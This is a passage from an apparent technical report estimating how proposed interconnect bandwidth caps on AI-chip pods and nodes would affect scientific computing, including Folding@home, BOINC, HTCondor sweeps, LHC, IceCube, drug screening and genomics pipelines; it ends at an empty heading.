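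This is good evidence that a slow network does not prevent scientific computing on a very large scale, but it comes from problems that researchers had spent two decades recasting to suit such a network. Larson and colleagues argue that better algorithms can adapt many calculations that look unsuitable, and acknowledge that many others can't be adapted. Each unit also has to fit on a single volunteer's device. The largest system in the 2021 paper had about 450,000 atoms and could fit on a home GPU. A pod would allow larger units, because one task could occupy several of its chips.

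By the end of October 2025, the project had shrunk to about 25 petaFLOPS on the converted measure, roughly a fortieth of the 2021 paper's estimate for the peak. It still produces results. Folding@home's *Happy 2026! (belated)* (2026) reports a possible new way to attack KRas, a protein involved in many cancers, and an explanation of how certain mutations disable BRCA1, a protein important in breast cancer. It also describes a year of disruption from cuts and threatened cuts to US federal grants. A team at Microsoft has used the project's data to train an AI model that imitates the simulations with a fraction of the computation, so inference may eventually replace some of this simulation work.

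### BOINC and checking by repetition

Most other volunteer projects use BOINC, free software that originated at the University of California, Berkeley. A volunteer installs one program and chooses which projects to support. Each project runs its own server to hand out tasks and collect results. Most of these projects are far smaller than Folding@home was in 2020. GPUGRID, which also simulates molecules, had 1,754 active computers according to its 2026 page *View breakdown by BOINC version*. World Community Grid's *By project* lists four active research projects, including searches for markers of cancer and arthritis and a study of African rainfall.

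Volunteer computing projects rely on strangers' machines, which may return wrong results because of faults or tampering. Einstein@Home, which searches astronomical data for spinning neutron stars, sends each task to at least two computers and accepts the result only if their outputs match. If they don't, it sends the task to another computer. World Community Grid also requires two matching results. Folding@home normally runs each task once and relies on digital signatures and error checks in the software.

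Running each task twice halves the useful output but does not change how much data each chip moves per day, because the second copy takes as long as the first and its files are the same size. An owner running the tasks in a private pod could usually skip the second copy.

The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search has its own software and looks for primes of the form 2<sup>p</sup> − 1. Its basic task is nearly ideal for volunteer computing because it transfers so little data. The input is the exponent p, and the answer is a yes or no with a short check value. For many years a second computer repeated every test. Since 2020 the software has been able to produce a proof that another machine can verify in a small fraction of the time, although the proof is a much larger file than the answer. Data-centre GPUs at scattered sites can also do this kind of work. In October 2024 the search found a record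 prime on an Nvidia A100 in Dublin, one of many cloud GPUs that the volunteer Luke Durant was running across 17 countries.

### Comparing work units with the daily budgets

Few of these volunteers own a chip that a cap would cover, but the data volumes matter for a laboratory running similar simulations on data-centre GPUs. Under the limits calculated earlier, each chip could move 84 megabytes a day in a 128-chip pod or 10.8 gigabytes a day in an eight-chip node.

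Larson and colleagues thought an ideal unit would transfer about 100 kilobytes and compute for several hours to a few days, which would fit either budget easily. Around 2015 the traffic was still small. In the forum thread *Data usage (upload / download) during folding?*, a volunteer called parkut reported that one GeForce GTX 780 Ti had downloaded 506 megabytes and uploaded 995 over about 90 days, or about 11 megabytes of uploads a day. Another thread, *Core_21 traffic query*, describes heavier units of about 50 megabytes. A reasonably quick card could finish one in three hours, so it would download around 400 megabytes a day in the worst case.

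Running units like Appepi's for a full day produces about 350 megabytes of uploads. Data-centre chips are much faster than an RTX 2060, so the last row of the table assumes a chip that runs the same unit eight times as fast.

| Card | Data per day, busier direction | Share of 84 MB budget | Share of 10.8 GB budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 780 Ti, about 2015 | 11 MB | 13% | 0.1% |
| Worst case in *Core_21 traffic query* | 400 MB | 470% | 4% |
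| RTX 2060, 2025 | 350 MB | 410% | 3% |
| Chip eight times as fast | 2.8 GB | 3,300% | 26% |

The strictest limit would therefore slow even this workload. A pod of 128 cards like appepi's would be busy about 24% of the time, and a pod of the faster chips about 3%. Under the node limit, both would run at full speed.

The figures come from individual volunteers and vary widely between projects, but appepi's unit is not an isolated case. A GPUGRID volunteer reported a result file of 266 megabytes in *The server can't(?) handle files over 500.000.000 bytes*. In *Compressing Returned Work*, a Folding@home user complained of 350-megabyte returns and total traffic of 15 to 20 gigabytes a day, but did not say how many cards produced it. Appepi also quotes a statistics site's claim that an RTX 5090, one of the fastest gaming cards, finishes the same unit in half an hour. At that rate, the card would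 upload about 12 gigabytes a day, slightly more than the node budget, which could put the node limit in doubt. The claim is probably wrong, because the points that another volunteer earned on an RTX 5090 are more consistent with a time of about two hours.

Further compression is unlikely to help much. According to Artoria2e5, a volunteer in *Compressing Returned Work*, the format for the atoms' positions already rounds them and stores differences instead of full values.

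Saving fewer snapshots would help more. Appepi's unit saved one every 50 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) of simulated time. Larson and colleagues used snapshots a nanosecond apart for much of their early work, and saving at that interval would produce a twentieth as many. If snapshots make up nearly all of the upload, the RTX 2060 would then send about 17 megabytes a day and fit under the strictest limit, while the faster chip would send about 140 and still exceed it. However, Larson and colleagues warn that nanosecond gaps can hide scientific details such as the order in which hydrogen bonds form.

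A laboratory could instead keep the snapshots on disks inside the pod and analyse them there. The table of transition probabilities for the spike's 3,000 states has nine million entries, or 72 megabytes at eight bytes each, and summarises more than a millisecond of simulation. If several pods shared the work, they would first need a common set of states. Each pod would then send out only its transition counts, which would be added together at the end. Other researchers would get the table but not the trajectories used to compute it, unless the laboratory could send those out during a scheduled transfer window.

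## Parameter sweeps and shared high-throughput pools

A parameter sweep runs one program many times with different settings. An engineer might simulate a wing at ten speeds, ten angles, ten air densities and ten temperatures, which makes 10,000 runs. No run depends on another's result, so the sweep is embarrassingly parallel and doesn't require the special methods that Folding@home's researchers had to invent.

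Sweeps are common even on machines built for tightly coupled work. *Exascale Workflow Applications and Middleware* (Alsaadi, Hategan-Marandiuc and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of teams preparing software for the US Department of Energy's largest supercomputers. The most common type of workflow was a set of runs, often a sweep with settings fixed in advance. However, only 15 of 29 teams replied, and teams that run one big simulation were probably less likely to answer.

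### How HTCondor runs a sweep

HTCondor, free software from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, distributes tasks among machines and collects the results. The project's own list of users, published by HTCSS, includes a pool of 350,000 processor cores at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. (A core is a part of a CPU that can run a task by itself.)

The researcher first separates what stays the same across tasks from what changes. In a lesson from OSG (2026), a US consortium for shared scientific computing, every task uses the same program and data file to fit a straight line to life expectancy over time, but for a different country. The researcher lists the countries in a text file and writes a "submit file" that specifies the program, its inputs, and the memory and disk space each task needs.

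One line in the submit file then creates all the tasks. According to a guide from CHTC, the university's high-throughput computing centre, HTCondor can create one task for each line of a list, and a line can hold several settings, such as a state and a year. If the input files are numbered, the instruction can be as short as "queue 150", the example in HTCondor's *Submitting a Job*.

HTCondor next looks for a machine for each task. Every task has a description of what it needs, and every machine has a description of its hardware and the terms on which its owner lends it. According to HTCondor's *Matchmaking with ClassAds*, an owner may accept tasks only at night and when nobody is typing. HTCondor pairs a task with a machine only if each meets the other's requirements, and uses their preferences to choose among the possible pairs. Requesting more than a task needs can therefore reduce the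 number of machines able to run it. Dorros (2026), in *OSG School Students Build HTC Skills to Advance Their Research*, reports that Andreas Kirchner, a physicist at Duke University, had simulations that could run on only 15% of the available machines. He raised that to 86% by changing what his jobs requested.

Some tasks fail, and others are interrupted when a machine's owner wants it back. HTCondor returns an interrupted task to the queue, and the task starts again from the beginning unless the program has saved a checkpoint. Researchers can write a rule for rerunning tasks that end in an error. The rule in OSG's *Large Scale Computation with HTCondor* reruns a failed task after ten minutes, up to five starts in all, in case the first machine only lacked some software. A failure loses only the time spent on that task and doesn't delay the others.

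When a task finishes, HTCondor copies its output back to the computer the researcher submitted the task from. A script can then combine the results, for instance into a table of settings and scores.

The settings and scores are tiny. If each of 10,000 tasks returns 100 bytes, the whole sweep returns a megabyte, which takes eight seconds at Scher and Thiergart's limit of 125 kilobytes per second. The program and its data are larger. In OSG's lesson, every task receives the complete data file but uses only one country's data. This hardly matters for a small table, but many researchers package their program with all the software it needs in a file called a container. If the container is 1 gigabyte and every task fetches it separately, 10,000 tasks transfer 10 terabytes, which takes two and a half years at that limit. If the pod keeps a copy, it downloads the container only once, which takes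 2.2 hours.

### Adaptive sweeps

A fixed grid of settings uses many runs on combinations that turn out uninteresting. An adaptive sweep instead works in rounds. The first batch covers the whole range coarsely, and a program then uses the scores to choose settings for the next batch, perhaps close to the best ones so far or in regions with few results. Starting shapes for the rounds of coronavirus simulations described earlier were chosen in a similar way.

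An adaptive sweep is loosely coupled, like those simulations, but its feedback can be very small. If each task returns ten settings and one score, at eight bytes per number, a round of 1,000 tasks returns 88 kilobytes, which takes less than a second to send under the strictest limit. Waiting for the slowest task in each round will usually take far longer, on any network.

Feedback sometimes involves more than a few numbers. In the survey by Alsaadi and colleagues, most respondents reported limited communication between tasks, but one team needed a continuous stream. The paper also describes workflows in which a machine-learning model steers the simulations. If that model is outside the pod and trains on complete simulation outputs, gigabytes may have to leave the pod every round.

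### The Open Science Pool

OSG runs the Open Science Pool, which lets researchers use spare machines as if they were one cluster. Universities, national laboratories and research collaborations across the US contribute the machines voluntarily. The pool is free for academic, government and non-profit researchers based in the US.

*A Proper Introduction to the OSPool* (Cartwright, 2026) explains how machines join the pool. When tasks are waiting, OSG's software sends requests to the contributing clusters, and each cluster's own scheduler treats them as ordinary jobs. Once a request starts running, its share of the machine temporarily joins the pool and accepts tasks through HTCondor. A cluster's administrators can also contribute capacity directly by starting a container with the same software.

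Since owners can reclaim most machines at any time, the pool suits short tasks. ACCESS's *OSPool*, a guide from a US programme that gives researchers access to shared computers, recommends independent tasks that each run on a single node and either finish or save a checkpoint within 20 hours. Users label tasks "medium" if they expect them to take under 10 hours, or "long" if under 20. The pool suspends medium tasks after 20 hours and long ones after 40. An older guide, ACCESS's *Open Science Grid*, warns that jobs that communicate between nodes run badly on the pool or not at all.

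According to OSG's *Computation on the Open Science Pool*, an ideal task uses one core and no GPU, runs for less than 10 hours, reads less than 500 megabytes and writes less than 1 gigabyte. Tasks with up to 10 gigabytes each way can still benefit from the pool. OSG advises researchers to consult it first for anything larger, though a data set of many terabytes is acceptable if they can split it into pieces.

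These guidelines permit much more traffic than the strictest cap. A task that writes 1 gigabyte in 10 hours averages 28 kilobytes per second, while each chip's share of the limit for a 128-chip pod is about 1 kilobyte per second. The task would fit easily on an eight-chip node limited to 1 megabyte per second, where each chip's share is 125 kilobytes per second. A task that writes 10 gigabytes in 20 hours averages about 139 kilobytes per second, which slightly exceeds even that larger share.

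According to Cartwright, 157 researchers completed 593,000 jobs on the pool on 13 July 2026, using 840,000 core-hours and 3.4 million file transfers. The average job used about 1.4 core-hours and nearly six transfers. The day's total is equivalent to 35,000 cores running for 24 hours. At that rate, the pool would provide about 307 million core-hours a year, which is similar to the more than 280 million hours ACCESS gives for 2021.

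The OSG consortium as a whole is several times larger than the Open Science Pool. It reports more than 1.2 billion CPU hours in 12 months, though that total includes organisations with their own pools. Most of the Open Science Pool's work runs on CPUs, so an interconnect cap would affect it only if the limit were enforced in a network switch that CPU servers share with AI chips.

### Virtual drug screening

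Drug researchers often start from a protein involved in a disease and look for a small molecule that fits into a pocket on its surface, called a binding site. Virtual screening tests candidates by computer before anybody makes them. Each test needs only descriptions of one molecule and one binding site, so a library of billions of molecules splits into billions of independent tests.

*EXSCALATE* (Gadioli, Vitali and colleagues, 2021) screened more than 70 billion molecules against 15 binding sites on 12 coronavirus proteins. For each molecule and site, the program placed the molecule in the site in 256 starting positions and adjusted each one using a quick geometric test. It then applied a slower chemical score to the 30 most promising positions and kept the best result. Two Italian supercomputers, with about 9,200 GPUs in total, made roughly a trillion evaluations in 60 hours.

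The researchers divided the library into about 3,400 batches rather than run each machine as one job, which a single broken node might have stopped. Each batch ran on 32 nodes for about five minutes per binding site. With four GPUs per node, a batch happened to use 128 GPUs, the same number as in Scher and Thiergart's pod.

In the program's input format, the library takes up 59 terabytes, or about 17 gigabytes per batch. At 125 kilobytes per second, the input for five minutes of work would take nearly 39 hours to arrive. The tests are independent of one another, but each GPU processes about 550 molecules a second, so it soon needs more input.

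The owner of a capped pod could greatly reduce this traffic. Gadioli and colleagues tested the whole library against one site before starting on the next. A pod that tested each batch against all 15 sites before fetching another would have 75 minutes of work per delivery. It could also receive the molecules in a compact text format, which describes the entire library in 3.3 terabytes, and compute their three-dimensional shapes itself. Each batch would then take 2.2 hours to arrive. The chips would still be idle part of the time, but delivery would take less than twice as long as the work, instead of more than 450 times as long. Reusing each batch for all 15 sites would be enough on its own to meet the eight-chip node's limit.

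The original run also had to limit its output, because saving every position that received a chemical score would have required 26,000 terabytes. The researchers saved only each molecule's name and best score. They could recompute a position when needed, because the program always gives the same result for the same molecule. The paper gives the size of the results as 7.3 terabytes in one place and 64 in another. The larger figure is about what 15 separate rankings would need if each listed every molecule again. A pod could send out much less by reporting only the best candidates for each site.

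A slower, more careful test needs less bandwidth. *A Review on Parallel Virtual Screening Softwares for High Performance Computers* (2021) reports a screen of a billion compounds in 21 hours on the Summit supercomputer. If the run used all of Summit's roughly 27,600 GPUs, each one handled a molecule about every two seconds. With input files like those in *EXSCALATE*, each GPU would have needed about 400 bytes per second, which is under the pod's limit.

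### Neutrino simulation on 51,500 cloud GPUs

The IceCube observatory consists of 5,160 light sensors buried in the ice at the South Pole. Neutrinos are particles that rarely interact with anything, but when one hits something in or near the detector, the collision can produce charged particles that give off blue light. Physicists infer the neutrino's direction and energy from the light that reaches the sensors. To do that well, they need to know how the ice's scattering and absorption of light vary with depth and direction.

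IceCube's program simulates each photon separately. It draws a random distance at which the ice will absorb the photon and another at which the photon will scatter, moves the photon to the scattering point, and checks whether it has been absorbed or has hit a sensor on the way. If neither has happened, the program draws a new direction and distance and repeats the process. Photons don't affect one another, so a GPU can follow thousands at once and different GPUs can work on different files.

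Sfiligoi, Wuerthwein and colleagues (2020), in *Running a Pre-Exascale, Geographically Distributed, Multi-Cloud Scientific Simulation*, tried to rent as many GPUs as Amazon, Microsoft and Google would let them have for a few hours. They reached 51,500 GPUs of eight types across 28 cloud regions and used about 100,000 GPU-hours. HTCondor managed all of them as a single pool. Two-thirds of the machines joined within about half an hour. The team's main concern with HTCondor was the security check for each new machine, so they put helper programs in the major regions to share that work. Persuading the companies to rent out so many GPUs took longer than setting up the technology.

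A cap on chip interconnects would not have slowed the run, but data storage took more care. Beforehand, the team copied the input files to cloud storage in each region and built the software into the machines' starting images. They made many extra copies of the files because they didn't know where GPUs would be available. Jobs wrote their results to storage in the same region, and the team fetched them after the run. The team had measured over a terabit per second between machines and storage within a region before the run, and warned that slow transfers would have wasted expensive GPU time.

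SDSC (2020), the supercomputer centre where Sfiligoi works, reports about 101,000 jobs in this run and 151,000 in a second, which used 15,000 GPUs for a working day. In the talk abstract *Bursting into the public Cloud*, Sfiligoi (2020) says that the two runs moved about 50 terabytes to and from the clouds and that "networking is not a limiting factor". That is about 200 megabytes per job. Jobs in the first run averaged just under an hour, so each GPU needed roughly 57 kilobytes per second.

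Sfiligoi's conclusion holds for the networks he used, and it would hold for the eight-chip node with its share of 125 kilobytes per second. In a 128-chip pod with the strictest limit, the same GPUs would be idle more than 98% of the time. Newer hardware makes the comparison worse. An Nvidia V100, the fastest GPU in the run, finished a typical file in 24 minutes, and at 200 megabytes per file it would need about 139 kilobytes per second, slightly more than its share of the node limit. (The 50 terabytes include traffic in both directions, so a cap that counts each direction separately would be somewhat more lenient.)

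### Particle collisions at CERN

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN collides particles, and detectors record the debris of each collision, which physicists call an event. Events don't affect one another, so physicists can split a million of them among a thousand computers, process them in any order, and add up the counts at the end. The work is as independent as any parameter sweep, and it also involves some of the largest data flows in science.

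The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid does this work at more than 140 sites (Litmaath 2026, *WLCG evolution towards the High-Luminosity LHC*). CERN's *The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG)* lists about 1.4 million cores and over 2 million tasks a day. The sites exchange up to 10 petabytes of data daily (Ellis 2024, *The WLCG Data Challenge*), or an average of up to 83 kilobytes per second per core. This average counts only transfers between sites, not reads from a site's own disks.

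Reading from local disks can be far more demanding. In *The 200 Gbps Challenge*, Held, Albin and colleagues (2025) tested the last stage of the work, in which a physicist repeatedly runs an analysis over files the experiment has already prepared. They made each file a separate task. At the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, about 1,300 worker processes read 40 billion events from 64,000 files and sustained more than 200 gigabits per second for roughly 15 minutes. Each worker therefore read about 19 megabytes per second, which is 19 times the limit for an entire eight-chip node.

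The workers could not have read the files from distant sites fast enough, so the team put caches (local stores for recently used data) on the same network and filled them before the measurement. This is realistic because physicists run similar analyses over the same files many times. Filling caches in advance would also help under a cap, but it would be slow. The run read 30 terabytes, which would take almost a year to arrive at 1 megabyte per second and 7.6 years at 125 kilobytes per second.

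The test did only the reading and unpacking and left out the physics calculations that would follow. A full analysis would do more computing for each byte and draw data more slowly. Simulating collisions is lighter still: in the measurements by Thain and colleagues, a simulation for CMS, one of the LHC's two largest experiments, needed only about 4 kilobytes per second per processor once shared files stayed local. Both tasks are embarrassingly parallel and serve the same experiment, but their data rates differ by a factor of several thousand. (The simulation ran on much older processors, which accounts for part of the gap.)

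Physicists already work hard to shrink their data. *A study of CMS analysis pipelines through the Integration Challenge* (2026) describes a compact format that stores an event in about 1 kilobyte, less than 1% of the size of the full reconstruction, and serves more than half of CMS analyses. Many analyses end in histograms, which are smaller still because they only record how many events fall in each range. A pod with the event files on its own disks could send out the histograms under any of the proposed limits.

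Demand for bandwidth is still growing. An upgraded collider is due to start in 2030, and GÉANT (2025), which runs Europe's research network, expects it to need between 4.8 and 9.6 terabits per second. In a February 2026 test by Melo, Gamboa and colleagues (*WLCG Mini-Capability Challenge*, 2026), one American site raised its transfer speed from 60 to 90 gigabits per second by adjusting the settings of its transfer machines. The higher speed is 90,000 times Scher and Thiergart's limit for a pod.

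Few of the grid's machines would count as AI chips today, but that may change, since Litmaath expects more of the reconstruction work to run on GPUs. He also warns that new analysis centres need fast local storage and networks to keep input data from becoming the bottleneck.

### 347 terabytes in a week of lessons

Large data flows also occur outside giant experiments. In July 2026, 55 researchers attended the OSG School, a week-long course in high-throughput computing. Dorros reports that by the end they had run 165,804 jobs on the Open Science Pool, used 9.5 CPU-years and transferred 347 terabytes through the Open Science Data Federation, OSG's system for delivering files to jobs.

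Nine and a half CPU-years are about 83,000 core-hours. The students therefore moved 4.2 gigabytes per core-hour, or 1.2 megabytes per second for each busy core. A single core at that rate would exceed the proposed node limit, which allows 1 megabyte per second for all eight chips.

These jobs were exercises from a training course, so they are not typical of research. They lasted only half an hour on average, and part of the course was about moving data. Many of the transfers were probably the same files being sent again, which caches near the machines can supply. Still, the jobs moved about 2 gigabytes each on average, even though they were independent and ran on a pool meant for such jobs.

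The table compares this rate with the other workloads' rates. Each chip's share is about 1 kilobyte per second under the pod limit and 125 kilobytes per second under the node limit.

| Workload | Data per core or GPU | Multiple of pod share | Multiple of node share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ideal" pool task with the largest output and longest run | 28 KB/s | 28 | 0.2 |
| IceCube cloud runs | 57 KB/s | 58 | 0.5 |
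| LHC grid, traffic between sites | 83 KB/s | 85 | 0.7 |
| Virtual screening in *EXSCALATE* | 450 KB/s | 460 | 3.6 |
| OSG School | 1.2 MB/s | 1,200 | 9 |
| LHC analysis test | 19 MB/s | 20,000 | 150 |

The rates for virtual screening and the LHC analysis test are for reading from storage at the same site. They would count in full against a cap only if that storage were outside the pod's boundary, as a file server shared by a whole data centre would be. The rows for the pool task, the LHC grid, the OSG School and the LHC analysis test are for CPU cores, and an AI chip that did the same work faster would need a proportionally higher data rate.

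## Genomics pipelines

A genomics pipeline is a chain of programs that turns the output of a DNA sequencing machine into a list of places where a person's genome differs from a standard one. Hospitals use these lists to diagnose inherited diseases, and researchers compare them across large populations. Each person's genome can be analysed without data from anyone else's, so the basic work is embarrassingly parallel and a cap on links between chips would not affect it. A cap on all chip traffic would slow it severely, because the analysis starts from tens of gigabytes per person, which GPUs can now process in under an hour.

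### From raw reads to a list of variants

A human genome has about 3.1 billion positions, each occupied by one of four chemical letters. The most widely used sequencing machines can read only short stretches of DNA, so laboratories break many copies of the genome into short fragments, and the machines read about 150 letters from each end of a fragment. Because the machines make errors, laboratories read every position many times. The usual standard is 30-fold coverage, an average of 30 reads per position, which takes about 620 million reads.

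The reads go into a FASTQ file, which lists their letters along with a quality score for each letter, an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. The file contains no information about where in the genome a read belongs. Working that out is the first job of the standard workflow, which is built around the Genome Analysis Toolkit (GATK), free software from the Broad Institute. Samarakoon, Fournous and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking accelerated next-generation sequencing analysis pipelines*, used a typical version as their baseline:

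1. An alignment program compares each read with a reference genome and finds the position it matches best.
2. A second program sorts the reads by position and stores them in a BAM file.
3. GATK marks duplicates, which are reads that come from copies of the same original fragment. Ten copies of one fragment are no better evidence than one.
4. GATK recalibrates the quality scores. It counts how often letters with a given score disagree with the reference, then corrects scores that were too high or too low.
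5. A variant caller examines the reads stacked up at each position. If 14 out of 30 show a G where the reference has an A, the person probably inherited one of each. If only one does, it is probably an error.

The result is a VCF file, a list of variants. Marangoni, Furia and colleagues (2026) built the *GeNePi* pipeline at the Italian Institute of Technology. They report about 5 million variants for a typical person, which their filters reduce to four or five candidates if a doctor is only interested in genes linked to hereditary breast and ovarian cancer.

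### Splitting the work by person and by region

A laboratory with 22 genomes can run 22 separate pipelines, and GeNePi starts each person's analysis independently. *Optimizing the Variant Calling Pipeline Execution on Human Genomes Using GPU-Enabled Machines* (Kumar, Rao and Sanders, 2025) describes a system in which different machines can run different stages for the same person, but each stage runs on a single machine. The machines send each other only brief signals that a stage has finished, and they pass the genome data through files on shared storage.

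The work on one person's genome can also be divided. The variant caller needs only the reads near the position it is examining, so the software can scatter regions of the genome among many processors and then gather the lists of variants in order, a method called scatter and gather. Alignment is even easier to divide, since any read can go to any processor. The steps between alignment and variant calling are harder to divide, because duplicate marking has to bring together all the reads that aligned to the same place, and recalibration requires a reduction to combine counts from the whole genome.

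*Accurate sequence variant genotyping in cattle using variation-aware genome graphs* describes variant calling for 49 cattle, split by both animal and chromosome into 1,421 parallel jobs, one for each of 29 chromosomes in each animal. Each job took between 22 minutes and 11 hours of processor time, and together the jobs accounted for 87% of the GATK workflow's 2,792 CPU-hours.

Splitting a genome also speeds up variant calling on GPUs. When Samarakoon and colleagues ran variant calling on a machine with eight H100s, it used only about 8 to 15% of the available GPU capacity for high-coverage genomes. Processing the chromosomes in parallel, or using the software's built-in option for splitting the genome, raised this to between 18 and 42%. With the built-in option, variant calling ran 245 to 329 times as fast as on CPUs, compared with at most 126 times without splitting.

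### File sizes and run times

*BINSEQ*, a paper on formats for storing reads, includes a test on a whole genome whose input file takes up 49.82 gigabytes as compressed FASTQ. Another format in the same test uses two bits per letter and takes up a little over half that space, enough for at most about 110 billion letters, or 35 for each position in the genome. By this estimate, the file's coverage is close to the 30-fold standard. Kumar and colleagues put the range of input sizes at 10 to more than 100 gigabytes.

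The input would take 13.8 hours to arrive at Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit of 1 megabyte per second for a node, and 4.6 days at Scher and Thiergart's limit of 125 kilobytes per second for a pod.

Marangoni and colleagues found that alignment and variant calling on CPUs took about 17 hours at 30-fold coverage and about 60 hours at 100-fold. In their tests, Parabricks, Nvidia's GPU version of the GATK workflow, was 10 to 78 times faster, depending on the GPUs. For 22 genomes sequenced on their own machine at 30- to 40-fold coverage, the GPU stage averaged 53 minutes per genome. The full pipeline, including further analyses, finished all 22 in 11 hours and 45 minutes.

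The table shows the bandwidth needed to process one genome after another without waiting for data, calculated by dividing the 49.82-gigabyte input by each of several run times. The measurements come from different genomes and machines, so the comparison is rough.

| Workflow | Time per genome | Bandwidth needed | Multiple of 1 MB/s | Multiple of 125 KB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATK on CPUs, Marangoni and colleagues | 17 hours | 0.81 MB/s | 0.8 | 6.5 |
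| Parabricks, *Rapid NGS Analysis on Google Cloud Platform* | 4.1–4.7 hours | 2.9–3.4 MB/s | 3 | 24–27 |
| Parabricks, Marangoni and colleagues | 53 minutes | 15.7 MB/s | 16 | 125 |
| Parabricks on four recent GPUs, claimed by NVIDIA | Under 10 minutes | Over 83 MB/s | Over 83 | Over 660 |

A CPU server running GATK takes 17 hours per genome and would just fit under the node limit. A GPU node under the same limit would receive a genome every 13.8 hours, so it would lose nearly all of its speed advantage and finish only about 1.2 times as many genomes as the CPU server.

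A full pod would need far more bandwidth, because it can process many genomes at once. Marangoni and colleagues found little reason to use more than four GPUs per genome. If each genome occupied four chips for 53 minutes, a pod of 128 chips would need about 500 megabytes per second, or 4,000 times Scher and Thiergart's limit.

Sequencing machines produce data at a similar rate to the GPU stage. The machine in Marangoni and colleagues' laboratory can sequence 44 to 50 genomes in a run of about 44 hours. At 49.82 gigabytes per genome, it produces 14 to 16 megabytes per second.

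The delay to each genome also matters, because a hospital trying to diagnose a seriously ill patient, unlike most users of high-throughput computing, can't wait long for a single result. The software could start aligning reads as they arrived, but it couldn't finish until it had them all. A test that now takes about an hour of computing would therefore take most of a day at the node limit and nearly five days at the pod limit.

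### Why faster chips and caching don't solve the problem

Each row of the table needs more bandwidth than the one above it because the computing takes less time for the same file. Faster software raises the bandwidth needed just as faster chips do. Marangoni and colleagues found that a newer version of Parabricks took 30% less time than an older one. *X-BQSR* (2026) presents a new GPU method for recalibrating quality scores. On one data set, it finished the counting part of recalibration in 95 seconds, compared with 830 seconds for Parabricks.

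GPUs may sit idle for lack of data even without a cap on interconnects. Samarakoon and colleagues saw GPU activity repeatedly fall to zero during alignment, probably because the chips were waiting for data from the disks. They couldn't confirm the cause because the software, Parabricks, is closed-source. A rented machine with eight H100s cost about 12 times as much per hour as one with four L4s, a cheaper Nvidia chip, but was only 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast. Under a cap, a laboratory would have even less reason to pay for the faster machine.

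Caching helps less here than in the virtual drug screen described earlier, because a person's reads normally go through the pipeline only once. The main shared file is the reference genome, which is about 3.1 gigabytes at one byte per letter (the alignment program also needs an index of it). Keeping that file in the pod avoids fetching it again for each person, but each person's 50 gigabytes of reads must still be transferred into the pod.

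Researchers sometimes return to old reads when better software appears. *Rare heterozygous missense variants in VSX2 are associated with retinal detachment* used 490,560 genomes that the drug company AstraZeneca had realigned and reanalysed from files made in an earlier round of processing. Keeping the reads inside the boundary would avoid a second delivery in such cases, though it wouldn't speed up the first.

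Intermediate files are a more promising target. *GBZ-base and GAF-base* reports that another genome's aligned reads take up 69 gigabytes as a BAM file and 19 gigabytes as a CRAM file, which saves space by storing differences from the reference. If the shared storage in Kumar and colleagues' design were outside the pod, one stage would send out the BAM file and the next would fetch it back. Incoming traffic would rise from about 50 to 119 gigabytes per person, and receiving it all would take 33 hours at the node limit or 11 days at the pod limit. Keeping the file on local disks would avoid the extra traffic.

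CRAM files shorten the transfer of any data that still has to cross the boundary. A 19-gigabyte input would arrive in 5.4 hours at the node limit or 1.8 days at the pod limit. Keeping up with a 53-minute analysis would still require 6 megabytes per second, well above both limits. In tests of a widely used pipeline in *Scalable and efficient DNA sequencing analysis on different compute infrastructures*, switching from BAM to CRAM reduced processor time for the early stages but increased memory use by 34%.

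### Alternatives to AI chips

A laboratory could avoid some caps by doing the work on other hardware. Illumina, which makes sequencing machines, sells DRAGEN, a system that uses FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be reconfigured for a particular task. Samarakoon and colleagues found that DRAGEN aligned reads 23 to 31 times as fast as their CPU pipeline, about the same speed as Parabricks on eight H100s. AstraZeneca used DRAGEN in Amazon's cloud to process its half a million genomes. In the Google Cloud benchmark, Sentieon, a commercial program optimised for CPUs, took 3 to 3.8 hours per genome and beat Parabricks.

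An agreement that restricted only named AI chips would probably leave these options open, so it would affect genomics much less than the table suggests. Switching would cost money, because DRAGEN and Sentieon require paid licences. Marangoni and colleagues chose Parabricks partly because it is free. They also valued GPUs because the same machines can do other research, including machine learning. Scher and Thiergart recommend housing AI chips separately from other computing so that verification doesn't disrupt unrelated work. This would be awkward for a research centre that uses the same GPUs for genomics and machine learning.

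None of these substitutes would help if the limit were in a network switch that all the machines shared. DRAGEN processes the same reads as Parabricks, so at a similar speed it must receive them at about the same rate.

### Joint genotyping

Researchers studying a population often want to look for variants in everybody's data together, which is called joint genotyping. A few uncertain reads in one person may look like errors, but similar reads in hundreds of others make a real variant more likely. According to *Lessons from national biobank projects utilizing whole-genome sequencing for population-scale genomics* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), joint genotyping also makes calls more consistent and reduces false positives.

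In GATK's version, the first stage processes each person separately and records the evidence at every position, including positions with no variant. The second stage collects everyone's evidence for one region and determines who has which variant there. People can therefore be processed independently in the first stage, and regions in the second. Moving between the stages requires reshuffling a lot of data, because every regional job needs a slice of every person's file.

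That reshuffling goes through storage, and the regional jobs do not need to communicate with one another. In the cattle study, joint genotyping took 2 to 14 hours per chromosome and used at most about 17 gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary server can provide.

UK Biobank, a long-term health study of about half a million people, did this on a much larger scale. *The sequences of 150,119 genomes in the UK Biobank* describes joint calling with the program GraphTyper, which reads the aligned data directly. The team divided the genome into windows of 50,000 letters, with an extra 1,000 at each end to avoid losing anything at the edges. Most jobs used 12 processor cores and 60 gigabytes of memory. About 1% needed twice as much of both, and one job needed 48 cores and 1,000 gigabytes. In total, the team reserved 5.8 million CPU-hours.

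Joint genotyping can thus need very large storage and occasionally a machine with a lot of memory, but it doesn't need fast links between machines. If each person's CRAM file took up 19 gigabytes, like the one above, each window would have required about 47 gigabytes of reads from 150,119 files. The average job would have run for nearly eight hours, so it would have needed about 1.7 megabytes per second from storage, which exceeds the node limit even though the work ran on CPUs.

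To reduce unnecessary reading, the team cut the index of each person's file down to the entries for one window and copied the matching part of the reference genome to the local disk.

For very large groups, calling variants in each person separately and merging the results, which Lee and colleagues call aggregation, takes less computation. *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants* (Carss, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.04 billion single-letter variants from joint calling and 1.08 billion from an aggregated DRAGEN data set. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because the programs and filters differ. The aggregated set contained about 99% of the known single-letter variants in well-studied test genomes, with very few false ones, so researchers can often avoid going back to everyone's reads.

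### De novo assembly

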